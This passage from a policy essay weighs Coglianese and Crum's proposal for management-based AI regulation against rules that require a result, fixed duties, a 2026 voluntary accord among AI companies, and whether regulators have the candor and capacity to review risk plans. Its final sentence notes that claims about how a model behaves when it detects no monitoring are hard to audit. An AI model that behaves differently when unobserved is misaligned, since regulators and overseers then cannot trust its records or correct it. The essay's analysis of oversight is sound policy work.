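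Rules that require a result instead of a design work better for narrow products than for general-purpose ones. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a model that takes restaurant orders. A regulator could check how accurately it passes orders to the kitchen, but if the restaurant later lets it answer questions about allergies, that standard would not cover a mistake that could kill someone. Disclosure rules have similar trouble with measurement, and liability applies only after someone has been harmed.

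Coglianese and Crum prefer management-based regulation, which requires a company to write a plan to identify and control its product's risks, carry it out, check the results and revise it. The government or outside auditors inspect the plan and the company's compliance with it, and regulators can order emergency audits if they learn of a serious fault. The regulator doesn't need detailed knowledge of every tool, because each company studies its own. Coglianese and Crum would combine this approach with other kinds of rules.

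The FDA's policy on products with several functions includes a little management-based regulation, since companies must assess how the functions affect one another. A voluntary version for AI may also be emerging. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on September 29. It provides for internal and external audits and scrutiny by company boards, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, and the White House is considering making it binding. Linking the accord to management-based regulation is an inference, and because the accord has no legal force, it lacks the enforcement that Coglianese and Crum have in mind.

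Their argument is convincing against detailed design rules but weaker against simple fixed duties. A regulator doesn't need to predict every use of a model to require a company to encrypt its weights or report a serious incident within 72 hours.

### Candor and capacity

The company knows its model best, but the obvious objection to having it write the plan is that it benefits if the plan makes the risks look small. Coglianese and Crum recognize part of this problem. They assume that companies have the right incentives, and warn that companies may make less effort if regulators stop paying attention.

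Regulators also need the capacity to evaluate risk plans. A company could submit an honest but inadequate 300-page plan, and a regulator without technical staff might not notice. Coglianese and Crum want regulators to have money, technology and talented people with varied expertise, but a law that requires risk plans doesn't supply any of these. Delays at the FDA suggest that even an agency with the right experts can struggle to get them to the right review in time.

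The embedded evaluators Amodei proposes could reduce reliance on the company's candor by observing tests and internal discussions themselves. They would need protection from dismissal by the company and permission to report directly to the regulator.

Regulators can also check some claims without much access. To test a plan's claim that an assistant won't rank job applicants, an auditor can paste in twenty résumés and ask for the best five. Claims about how a model behaves when it detects no monitoring are much harder to check, so the regulator would still depend heavily on the company's records.
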